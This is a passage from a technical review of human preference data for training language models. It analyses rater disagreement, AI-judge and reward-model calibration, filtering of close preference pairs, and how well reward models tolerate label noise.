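| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because of a model's limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
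| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on the recipient. Neither is wrong, and a reader could reasonably prefer either.

The prompts probably explain the difference in refusals more than the raters do. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke harmful responses, so its models had more requests to refuse.

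### Taste or error

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. They report that more than 75 percent of disagreements involve factors such as complexity, length or an unclear prompt. If they are right, a majority label discards a real minority preference. Reward models tend to favor one response about as strongly on pairs where raters disagree as on pairs where they agree.

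The 14 and 24 percent in the last row count pairs in which a response contained a hallucination, broken output or another mistake, so they are not rates of annotator error. Raters may disagree about such a pair because some missed the mistake, which is an annotator error, or because they all saw it and differed about how serious it was. The coding doesn't distinguish these two cases.

The other rows could also include annotator errors. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, without asking the raters for their reasons. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair whose responses differ in length, the coders could easily attribute the disagreement to length. Many pairs that raters agree on must also differ in length or format. Coding a sample of those pairs would have shown how much more common such differences are when raters disagree.

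The coders didn't always agree with one another. Their kappas for the full set of causes were 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. With samples this small, the difference between 14 and 24 percent could be due to chance.

Other studies suggest that error and inconsistency can be substantial. OpenAI's researchers reached 95 percent agreement on summaries after discussion, which would be surprising if most of their disagreements came from firm differences in taste. However, discussion can also pressure people to conform. In the small experiment described earlier, ten people did not choose the same response again in 24 of 75 repeated comparisons, and at least some of that inconsistency must be noise rather than stable taste.

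Taste probably explains many disagreements about length and format, where neither response has to be better for everyone. But Zhang and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish what share of all disagreements taste explains. Having the same annotators repeat some comparisons would give a better estimate.

### Crowdworkers and experts

MultiPref's mix of two crowdworkers and two experts per pair makes it possible to test whether the two groups prefer different responses. MultiPref's creators assumed that raters within each group don't vary. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that this was wrong, since the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 percent of pairs. (The verdicts include ties, so this isn't comparable to disagreement on a forced choice.)

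Each group had only two raters, so any disagreement within a group left it without a majority. Jha therefore based the main analysis on the 2,885 of the 10,461 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these pairs, including those where only one group called a tie, and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent.

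Jha also tried several rules for assigning a verdict to a divided group, applied to all 10,461 pairs:

| Verdict when a group's two raters differ | Groups choose opposite winners |
|---|---|
| Leave the pair out (2,885 pairs remain) | 9.2% |
| Call it a tie | 2.5% |
| Response B if either chose it, otherwise a tie | 9.4% |
| Response A if either chose it, otherwise a tie | 16.8% |
| Response A if either chose it, otherwise response B | 29.8% |

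The last rule creates many of the reversals it counts. If one expert chooses A while the other expert and both crowdworkers choose B, the rule records the experts as choosing A and the two groups as disagreeing, even though three of the four raters chose B.

In about 265 pairs, both experts preferred one response and both crowdworkers preferred the other. These reversals make up 2.5 percent of all 10,461 pairs, as the table shows, and 9.2 percent of the 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous. Jha calls 9.2 percent a floor, arguing that pairs with unanimous groups are easier, but that figure describes only those pairs. The minimum for the whole dataset is 2.5 percent.

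A more serious problem is that two groups can reach opposite verdicts even if they don't differ. Suppose all raters come from one pool, nobody declares a tie, and each rater has a 0.82 probability of choosing the more popular response in every pair. When two teams of two raters each agree internally, the teams will choose opposite winners about 9 percent of the time. The 9.2 percent could therefore come from ordinary variation among individuals.

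MultiPref's individual votes can be used to check directly whether experts and crowdworkers differ. If the two groups were interchangeable, the two experts would be on the same side in a third of the pairs with two votes for each response, so about 800 such pairs would be enough for chance to explain all 265 reversals. A much smaller number of these pairs would be evidence of a real difference between the groups, but Jha doesn't report how many there were.

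Another of Jha's results is better evidence that the crowd and the experts differ. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd's verdicts 3.7 to 6.9 points more often than with the experts'. If the two groups were interchangeable, each judge should agree with both equally often. But the gap could also arise because the experts were less consistent, so it doesn't prove that the groups have different preferences.

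The disagreements largely cancel out in averages, whatever their cause. Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by experts' verdicts and by crowdworkers' verdicts and got the same order both times. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, and Jha estimates that a shift of this size would change at least one model's rank 28 percent of the time with six models and 86 percent of the time with ten. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels used in training on preference pairs are reliable.

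### Why most datasets cannot settle these questions

Researchers can tell whether two groups have different preferences only if several people from each group rate the same pairs and the dataset records who gave each rating. Most public datasets don't meet both conditions. Summarize from Feedback usually has one label per pair. OpenAssistant publishes a merged ranking. HelpSteer2 originally contained only aggregated scores, although Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations.

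In PRISM, a 2024 dataset that Jha also considered, one participant rated the responses in each conversation, so no two people judged the same pair. The ratings record what a person preferred in a particular conversation, but they don't provide a vote share for a pair. If two groups of participants appear to have different preferences, it may be because they had different conversations. The effects of vendor and language are similarly hard to separate in HelpSteer3-Preference.

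Rater identities also show how many people produced most of a dataset. At one stage of HH-RLHF's collection, about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80 percent of the data, and a small number of very active volunteers contributed a large share of OpenAssistant. A p estimated from such data mainly describes those few people's preferences. If each vote included the rater's identity, researchers could check whether a few raters cast most of the dissenting votes, and whether those raters are careless or consistently prefer something different.

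## Confidence measured by AI judges and reward models

A model can give a confidence value to every pair in a dataset, including the many pairs that only one person judged. But the value comes from one model, or from a few closely related ones, and it can be far from the share of people who would choose each response.

### How a model produces a confidence value

The simplest method is to have an AI judge score both responses and subtract one score from the other. A judge that compares the responses directly can give a finer measure, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it writes one. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, the judge reads the prompt and both responses and must answer "(1)" or "(2)". If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log probabilities of the two answers, the judge's probability for the first response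 is

$$\hat p = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}$$

Judges often favor the response in a particular position, so the paper's procedure presents each pair in both orders and averages the results. Three invented cases show the effect:

| Judge's behavior | Probability for response A when A comes first | Probability for A when A comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors A in both orders | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
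| Picks whichever comes first | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Undecided in both orders | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Averaging keeps the bias from favoring either response, but it also makes a judge that follows position look like one that is undecided.

Developers can also ask a judge to state a probability in words, or sample its verdict several times and count the votes. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a variant called simulated annotators. Each prompt includes a few labeled examples from one human annotator so that the judge imitates that person. The method then combines the predictions for all the annotators.

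With several reward models, developers can average the margins, count how many models favor each response, or measure how much the margins differ.

### Equal scores in UltraFeedback

Guo and colleagues found that the two responses had equal quality scores in 17.0 percent of UltraFeedback's 383,000 pairs and in 12.1 percent of those in the binarized version.

Coarse scores create many such ties. A judge restricted to whole numbers would give a 4 to two responses whose underlying quality is 3.6 and 4.4, but different scores to responses at 3.4 and 3.6, which are closer together. Averaging several ratings produces finer steps, but responses with different strengths can still tie. For example, ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 2 on four criteria have the same average as four ratings of 4. As a rough guide, if scores were independent and spread evenly over k values, 1/k of the pairs would tie, so a tie rate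 of 17 percent corresponds to about six values in regular use.

The tie rate also depends on the judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports tie rates of 24.8 percent for GPT-5.2, 57.8 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 59.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 on the same sample of 500 prompts. Switching judges could therefore more than double the number of ties, even if the responses stayed the same.

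Guo and colleagues give an example of a tie that binarizing hides. The prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both responses mention dancing, choreography and the founding of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5. In the binarized file, the chosen response is the one that ends with "Confidence: 95%". Training on this pair pushes a model towards adding such statements, although GPT-4's scores gave no reason to prefer them.

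Guo and colleagues could find these ties because the scores were still available. Rescaling the scores cannot break the ties, since equal scores stay equal. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found that order-preserving rescaling brought scores closer to the true quality levels but didn't improve the choice between responses.

### Two peaks in TL;DR and HH-RLHF

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* used its two-order procedure to relabel the original response pairs in Summarize from Feedback (called Reddit TL;DR in the paper) and in the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. The only judge was PaLM 2-L, a language model from Google. The labels run from 0.5 to 1 because the paper always treats the response the judge preferred as the first one.

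The paper's main text and appendix describe the resulting histograms differently. According to the main text, the labels concentrate in high-confidence regions such as 0.95 to 1.0. The appendix, which contains the histograms, describes two peaks, at 0.5 to 0.55 and at 0.95 to 1.0, with a long tail for the harmless data. The appendix is more reliable because it discusses the histograms in detail, while the main text only mentions them in passing. The judge therefore labeled many pairs as near-ties (a p between 0.45 and 0.55) and many others as clear. The text gives no percentages for either peak.

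Human agreement rates are also inconsistent with the main text's description. If nearly every pair had a p of at least 0.95, two people would agree at least 90 percent of the time, but the reported rates are about 63 percent for HH-RLHF and 72 percent for labelers in Summarize from Feedback. A distribution with two peaks could produce such rates only if the peak at the lower p were the larger one. If every pair were either a coin flip or certain, 56 percent of pairs would have to be coin flips to bring agreement down to even 72 percent.

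Even the two-peak description may not fit human preferences. The human votes in Summarize from Feedback suggested that people moderately favored one summary in many pairs, but the judge gave few labels in that range on the same dataset.

The labeling procedure may have contributed to the peaks. For TL;DR and the helpful data, the judge has to explain its reasoning before it chooses. A judge that has written that the first summary is more accurate will almost certainly answer "1". If it prefers the same summary in both orders, its average probability for that summary is close to 1. If its preference changes with the order, the average is close to 0.5, so few labels can fall in between. For the harmless data, the judge has to choose immediately, which might explain the long tail.

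The choice of responses seems to matter as well as the procedure, because the same judge gave a different spread of labels to other pairs. The paper paired each dataset's preferred responses with new ones from PaLM 2-L. Labels for these new pairs were more varied. In some datasets they peaked at moderate values such as 0.7 to 0.9, while in TL;DR they clustered near 0.5. However, one response in each new pair came from a version of the judge itself, which could have affected its labels.

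### Why a judge can be certain when people disagree

A judge can give a verdict with near certainty even when people disagree about it. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. The majority label is always the blunt answer, so a judge trained on majority labels should choose it with a probability close to 1. That probability correctly predicts the label but doesn't reflect the 40 percent of people who prefer the gentle answer.

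A judge is calibrated to human votes if, for example, people choose the first response in 70 percent of the pairs where the judge gives that response a probability of 0.7. The PaLM 2-L paper doesn't test this. Its only comparison with people covers 861 pairs of step-by-step plans for everyday tasks, on which the judge and the human picked the same winner 81.3 percent of the time. That rate would be the same whether the judge gave its favorites a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

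Even a calibrated judge can give a misleading histogram. Suppose half the pairs have a p of 0.5, the other half have a p of 0.9, and the judge gives both groups the same label, 0.7. The judge is perfectly calibrated, but its histogram shows no near-ties when half the pairs are near-ties. In general, a calibrated judge's labels are less spread out than the true values of p, because each label is the average p of the pairs that receive it. An overconfident judge has the opposite effect, pushing moderate values towards 0 and 1.

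### Tests of judge calibration

*Judging with Confidence* is the most detailed recent comparison of these methods. For each of 1,000 pairs, the target was the share of ten votes that went to a given response. The table shows the mean squared difference between the judge's probability and that share, and how often the judge picked the same winner after the responses swapped places.

| Source of the probability | Gemma-2-9B: error | Gemma-2-9B: same winner | Qwen-2.5-7B: error | Qwen-2.5-7B: same winner |
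|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.126 | 73% | 0.182 | 50% |
| Share of ten sampled verdicts | 0.125 | – | 0.192 | – |
| Probability of the answer | 0.116 | 80% | 0.178 | 65% |
| Probability of the answer, rescaled | 0.084 | 80% | 0.117 | 65% |
| Stated in words, after training on single votes | 0.076 | 89% | 0.089 | 90% |

Sampling thirty verdicts instead of ten hardly helped. Rescaling was much more effective. The method, called temperature scaling, divides the difference between the two answers' log probabilities by a constant T that developers fit on separate data:

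$$\hat p_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_1-\ell_2}{T}\right)$$

For example, a T of 3 changes a probability of 0.98 to 0.79. The verdict stays the same, so the large drop in error suggests that much of the original error came from overconfidence.

The best results came from training the judge to predict votes. After each prediction q, the judge received a reward of $1-(q-y)^2$, where y is 1 if the voter preferred the response in question and 0 otherwise. If a share p of voters prefer that response, the expected reward is

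$$1-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the judge's answer, so the reward is highest when q equals p. A judge can therefore learn vote shares from single votes. Training on 50,000 pairs with one vote each gave a lower error than training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. This suggests that spreading votes over more pairs works better, but the two judges also used different training methods, which could explain some or all of the difference.

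Even at the lowest error in the table, 0.076, estimates typically miss by about 0.28, partly because the ten-vote targets are noisy. A single estimate of 0.75 could therefore mean anything from a near-tie to near certainty.

A more serious limitation is that all the target votes were generated by another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, using randomly chosen personas, rather than collected from people. The paper's test on human data used only the majority verdict of three experts per pair. The trained Gemma judge matched that verdict 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for GPT-4. This shows that the training improved the judge's verdicts, but not that 70 percent of people would prefer a response when the judge gives it a 0.7.

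*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compares an AI judge's choices with human preference rates for written arguments on a single topic. In a study with 288 participants, the judge matched the human majority 72.0 percent of the time, and its choices correlated with the share of people who preferred each argument. The comparison does not test the judge's probabilities.

*OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking AI systems, fits the conversion to human votes directly. It first estimates a score $\hat s$ for each system from a judge's verdicts. It then predicts the chance that a person prefers system a to system b:

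$$\hat p = \sigma\big(\alpha_0+\alpha_1(\hat s_a-\hat s_b)\big)$$

The researchers fitted the intercept $\alpha_0$ and the slope $\alpha_1$ on four fifths of the human votes and tested the predictions on the rest. The average log loss was 0.56 to 0.57, depending on how they estimated the scores. Predicting a probability of 0.5 every time would give 0.69, and predicting 0.75 for a side that wins three quarters of the time would give 0.56. Judge scores therefore help predict human votes. But the prediction is the same for every prompt given to the same two systems, so it can't show which response pairs are close.

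Another approach is to make the distribution of a judge's scores match that of human ratings. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) does this by matching quantiles. If people give the top rating to 20 percent of responses, for example, the highest fifth of the judge's scores becomes the top rating. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, best matches the distribution of human labels. But matching distributions is a weak test of how well a judge compares individual pairs, because quantile matching would give the human distribution even to a judge that ranked responses at random.

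Some methods aim only to guarantee that a judge's most confident verdicts are reliable. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* describes how to calculate an upper limit on the error rate among verdicts above a chosen confidence threshold. For instance, if 59 such verdicts all match the human labels, the true error rate is below about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The limit helps a developer decide when to accept the judge's verdict without asking a person, but it doesn't show whether the pairs below the threshold are near-ties or hard for the judge.

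### When a reward model prefers the rejected response

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to check the labels in five public datasets: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, TuluDPO, ORPO and Code-Preference-Pairs. TuluDPO and ORPO are large mixtures of other preference data. Code-Preference-Pairs contains working programs paired with versions into which the dataset's creators inserted bugs.

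In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. The percentage was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to detect.

The remaining 20 to 30 percent is not a label error rate, because FsfairX makes mistakes too. Suppose every pair has a correct answer, the labels are wrong at rate e, and the reward model is wrong at rate s, independently of the labels. They then disagree at rate

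$$d = e(1-s)+s(1-e)$$

A disagreement rate of 25 percent could mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong and FsfairX is always right, or the reverse, or that each is wrong about 15 percent of the time. It can also arise without any mistakes. If the labels and FsfairX each choose at random on half the pairs and are both right on the other half, they will disagree on 25 percent of all pairs. Labelers in Summarize from Feedback disagreed with each other about as often, on 28 percent of pairs.

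Ties in UltraFeedback probably account for some of the conflicts. If Djuhera and colleagues' version has as many ties as the binarized one, 12.1 percent of its labels are arbitrary, and a reward model would contradict about half of those, or 6 percent of all pairs. For HelpSteer2, Djuhera and colleagues made the labels from mean ratings of qualities that include complexity and verbosity, so some responses may have won by being longer.

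FsfairX's errors are unlikely to be independent of the errors in the labels, because its training data included UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The model may have learned the mistakes it was supposed to find, and shared mistakes don't appear as disagreements. The disagreement rate could therefore be too low as well as too high.

The researchers repeated the analysis on TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, Skywork. The margins had a similar overall distribution, with more extreme values in both directions. But similar distributions don't show that both models scored the rejected response higher in the same pairs. The share of pairs where both did so would have been more informative.

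FsfairX's margins clustered near zero in HelpSteer2, but were more spread out in TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback, with many large positive values. The small margins in HelpSteer2 fit the human evidence, since annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference also mostly reported slight preferences. This makes the reward model more credible as a rough guide to whole datasets than as a check on individual labels.

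### Votes and spread among several reward models

An early attempt to reduce dependence on a single scorer was *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. All ten saw the same data, but in different random orders. For each pair, the paper calculated the average margin over the M models:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[r_m(x,y_w)-r_m(x,y_l)\big]$$

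It also calculated the standard deviation of the ten margins. Some pairs had a negative average margin, which means that the models scored the rejected response higher on average, even though they were trained on the opposite label. On validation data, the original labels agreed with GPT-4's more often when the average margin was larger. This supports using the average to find doubtful labels, although GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases.

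In one pair that the paper classed as an incorrect preference, the average margin was −5.86 and the standard deviation was 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that average corresponds to a p of about 0.003, meaning that only about 3 people in 1,000 would make the recorded choice. The label might be the work of a careless rater, but the reward models could also be far too confident.

Agreement among reward models is weak evidence about p because the models are so similar. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a typical setup in which five models share the same training data and settings. They differ only in the random seed, which changes the final layer's starting values and the order of the data. If the labels consistently favor longer responses, all five models will probably learn to favor them too.

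Votes among reward models can also exaggerate a small preference. Suppose p is 0.55 and ten reward models all estimate it correctly, each with a margin of 0.2. They vote 10–0 for the first response, although 45 percent of people would choose the other one. The spread of the margins doesn't measure how evenly people are split either. It is zero in this example, and it would also be zero if every model gave a margin of 5. A wide spread shows that the models' estimates of the margin are uncertain, perhaps because their training data had few similar pairs.

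Some reward models try to represent disagreement among people directly. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out, a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent a divided vote only by shrinking the margin. A Gaussian reward model instead gives each response an average reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer the first response is then

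$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In principle, this separates two similar responses from two very different responses that divide people. But preference pairs alone can't determine the values. An average difference of 1 with standard deviations of 1 gives a p of 0.76, and so does a difference of 2 with standard deviations of 2.

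Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per response, one showing whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one, are enough to determine both values. Preference datasets rarely include such labels, so the researchers generated them with other reward models and AI judges. The resulting estimates of human disagreement therefore depend partly on how well those models represent people.

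## Removing close pairs from a dataset

Many developers treat close pairs as noise and drop them before training. Wang and colleagues did this for HelpSteer2-Preference, and published each step of their filter and its effect on agreement.

### The HelpSteer filter, step by step

Each pair starts with three to five ratings from −3 to +3, where negative numbers favor the first response. Wang and colleagues discarded any answers of "neither response is valid" and then did the following:

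1. They kept the three ratings closest to one another.
2. They dropped the pair if those three ratings were more than 2 points apart, which removed 10 percent of pairs.
3. They averaged the three ratings and rounded the result to a whole number.
4. They dropped the pair if the result was 0, which removed 22 percent of the remaining pairs.

This left 7,118 pairs, about 70 percent of the original. The first two examples below come from Wang and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

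| Ratings | Three closest | Spread | Rounded average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, +2, +3 | −1, +2, +3 | 4 | – | Dropped in step 2 |
| −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | 2 | 0 | Dropped in step 4 |
| −2, +1, +1, +2 | +1, +1, +2 | 1 | +1 | Kept as "slightly better" |
| −3, −3, +2, +2, +3 | +2, +2, +3 | 1 | +2 | Kept as "better" |

In the last example, two of the five raters thought the first response was much better, but the released rating shows a solid preference for the second. Whether the filter keeps a divided pair depends partly on how many people rated it. Step 2 can never drop a pair with five ratings, because at least three of the five must favor the same response, and ratings on the same side of the scale are at most 2 points apart. If a fifth rater had given the first pair in the table a +2, the filter would have kept that pair and recorded it as "better".

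Step 4 also removes pairs that are not near-ties. Suppose a pair has a p of 0.7, with 70 percent of raters finding the first response slightly better and the rest finding the second slightly better. Three raters will split two to one 63 percent of the time, and the filter will drop the pair whenever they do.

HelpSteer3-Preference uses nearly the same filter, with two differences. Wang and colleagues dropped the whole pair if any annotator answered "neither response is valid". They also released the pairs that average zero and left them out only when training reward models, so other developers can decide what to do with them.

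### Why the filtered kappa doesn't measure reliability

Weighted kappa, the chance-corrected agreement statistic, was 0.489 for the raw HelpSteer2-Preference ratings. The first two filtering steps raised it to 0.843, and removing the pairs at zero raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability. But no rater changed an answer during filtering. Kappa rose because it was calculated only on the ratings that were kept, and those had been selected for agreement.

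The filter can produce perfect agreement even when raters have no preference. Suppose each of five raters flips a coin to choose between "slightly better" and "slightly worse". At least three of the coins always match, so the three ratings that the filter keeps are always unanimous, and kappa is 1.

| Coin-flipping raters per pair | Kappa, all ratings | Kappa, three closest ratings | Pairs left after dropping zeros | Final kappa |
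|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Real raters use the whole scale, but random answers across the whole scale still produce a high kappa. Three random raters reach about 0.83 after step 2 and 0.86 after step 4, barely below the published figures of 0.843 and 0.878. The real raters' raw kappa of 0.489 does distinguish them from random raters, who would score 0.

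The same problem affects comparisons between the two datasets. Wang and colleagues list a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference next to 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but the first figure appears to include pairs at zero, while the second excludes them. The HelpSteer2-Preference figure comparable to 0.890 is probably 0.843, which would make the gap between the datasets about four times as large.

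### Arguments for clear pairs and for close pairs

Removing close pairs reduces label noise. If p is 0.55, a single vote goes to the less popular response 45 percent of the time. If p is 0.95, that happens only 5 percent of the time.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) argues for keeping close pairs because a model has more to learn from each one. DPO scales the update from each pair in proportion to σ(−m), where m is the margin by which the model currently favors the chosen response. This factor is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and 0.05 when the margin is 2.94, so more training on a pair changes little once the model clearly prefers the chosen response.

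These arguments use "close" in different senses. The first is about pairs that divide people or leave them indifferent, and the second is about pairs whose responses a model can't yet rank. A pair can be clear to people and close for the model, as when one of two programs contains a bug that every programmer notices but the model misses. Such a pair is ideal for training because the label is reliable and the model still has something to learn. If people are evenly split, however, their labels push the model strongly in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel out on average.

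### Experiments on which pairs to keep

To test their argument, Qi and colleagues used an existing DPO-trained model to calculate the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. They then trained other models on the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps and, for comparison, on a random 10 percent and on the full dataset. The table shows reward-model accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and the length-controlled win rates of chat models trained with DPO.

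| Dataset | Accuracy: smallest gaps | Accuracy: random 10% | Accuracy: all pairs | Win rate: smallest gaps | Win rate: random 10% | Win rate: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.92% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.56% | 19.60% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.41% | 17.53% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.74% |

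The selected pairs beat the random ones in all eight comparisons. But reward models trained on all pairs were more accurate than those trained on the selected pairs on three of the four datasets, and also in a separate test on HH-RLHF (71.1 against 70.5 percent). Qi and colleagues report that their selection beats full-dataset training in over 67.5 percent of cases, but their reward-model table shows this for only 11 of 20 scores. The losses can be large for particular skills. On reasoning questions, the reward model trained on the selected Skywork pairs scored 61.4 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for the one trained on all the pairs.

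DPO training on the selected pairs matched or beat training on the full dataset. On Skywork, part of the advantage came from using less data, since training on a random tenth also beat training on the full set.

The selected pairs were probably not close, even by the scores of the model that selected them. Qi and colleagues ranked pairs by the signed gap, so a pair whose *rejected* response scored much higher counted as having a smaller gap than an evenly matched pair. Reward models contradict 20 to 30 percent of the labels in several public datasets. If the selecting model did so as often, the lowest 10 percent would consist entirely of pairs where it scored the rejected response higher. The theoretical argument for small gaps, however, assumes that gaps are never negative.

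A result on Stanford Human Preferences also fits this explanation. Selecting 5 percent of the pairs instead of 10 reduced accuracy from 70.6 to 62.8 percent, and the reason may be that the pairs with the most negative gaps contain many wrong labels. Lack of data is unlikely to be the main reason, because 5 percent of that dataset is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice the number selected from Skywork.

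Qi and colleagues also tested SDPO, a method from Gao, Li and colleagues' 2025 paper *Principled Data Selection for Alignment: The Hidden Risks of Difficult Examples*. By their description, SDPO does roughly the opposite, choosing pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty. It beat random selection for reward models on all four datasets, but never for DPO as measured by length-controlled win rate. The DPO result is weak evidence against choosing clear pairs, since researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own.

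Djuhera and colleagues got better results by removing pairs like those that Qi and colleagues may have selected. They dropped every pair in which the reward model FsfairX scored the rejected response higher, then trained two models with DPO on each of five datasets, with and without the filter. The filter raised average performance over 14 benchmarks in all ten cases, by 0.46 to 1.54 points. The gain was smallest for Llama on Code-Preference-Pairs, where the filter removed fewer pairs than in the other datasets, and largest for Qwen on HelpSteer2.

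This filter removes apparent reversals rather than close pairs. A pair with a margin of +0.01 stays, and a pair with a margin of −5 goes. It was also not enough by itself to produce a good mixture of datasets:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, average score | Qwen-2.5-7B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Mixture of all five datasets, reward filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
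| Mixture with prompt-quality and task filters, no reward filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Mixture with all filters | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Adding the reward filter to the other two raised scores by about 3.2 points, but using it alone gave worse results than the best single dataset unfiltered.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When a model contradicts a label, either the label or the model is wrong. Mislabeled pairs are harmful, but correctly labeled pairs that the model gets wrong are especially useful. Neither study separates the two kinds, so the net effect of removing them may depend on which is more common and on how good the scoring model is.

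Pan and colleagues built six versions of UltraFeedback to separate the effect of a wide gap from that of a higher-quality chosen response. They used a reward model's scores to control both the gap and the quality of the chosen responses. In the first four rows below, any two versions with the same average chosen score contain identical chosen responses.

| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | Length-controlled win rate |
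|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same, while using better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points. A developer who drops pairs with small gaps may therefore lose more than they gain if those pairs contain the best responses.

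But this experiment didn't test near-ties. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even the smallest average gap, 1.34, corresponds to a p of 0.79. The results indicate that widening a clear gap has little benefit, but not whether training on pairs with p near 0.5 does any harm. They also don't mean that chosen responses must be excellent. The bold-sections experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* showed that they needn't be.

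### How much label noise a reward model can tolerate

The case for removing close pairs depends on noisy labels doing serious damage. Shen and colleagues tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and votes from Chatbot Arena. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were flipped.

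The reported figures are less reassuring. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 percent of their peak accuracy. These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent. If a model's peak accuracy were 70 percent, keeping 95.4 percent of it would leave 67 percent, a modest loss, but keeping 78.9 percent would leave 55 percent, close to guessing. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, while every model trained on UltraFeedback kept at least 93 percent.

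It still seems surprising that so many wrong labels usually do so little damage to accuracy. The reason is that random flips shrink preferences without reversing them. If the flip rate is e, the share of labels that favor the first response changes from p to

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With a flip rate of 0.3, a p of 0.95 becomes 0.68 and a p of 0.55 becomes 0.52. The more popular response is still ahead in every pair, so a model with enough data can learn the correct order. But each p is only 40% as far from 0.5 as before, so detecting a preference takes about 6 times as many votes.

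The effect on confidence is much clearer. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Their calibration also improved. On UltraFeedback, the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30 percent flipped. This suggests that the original model was overconfident and the noise happened to correct some of that. Removing close pairs could have the opposite effect, because the model would see few cases in which a small margin is right.

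Flipping 30 percent of labels is equivalent to replacing the labels on a random 60 percent of pairs with coin tosses. A dataset could therefore contain many guesses and still train a fairly accurate reward model. But real guesses, unlike the flips, may depend on the content of the responses. If raters who see no difference in quality tend to pick the longer response, the model learns to score longer responses higher, and collecting more of these labels won't remove the bias.

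### Tie training

A developer can keep close pairs and balance their labels instead of removing them. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026) as a way to make models rely less on spurious features, such as length or flattery, which help predict the labels in training but don't make a response better.

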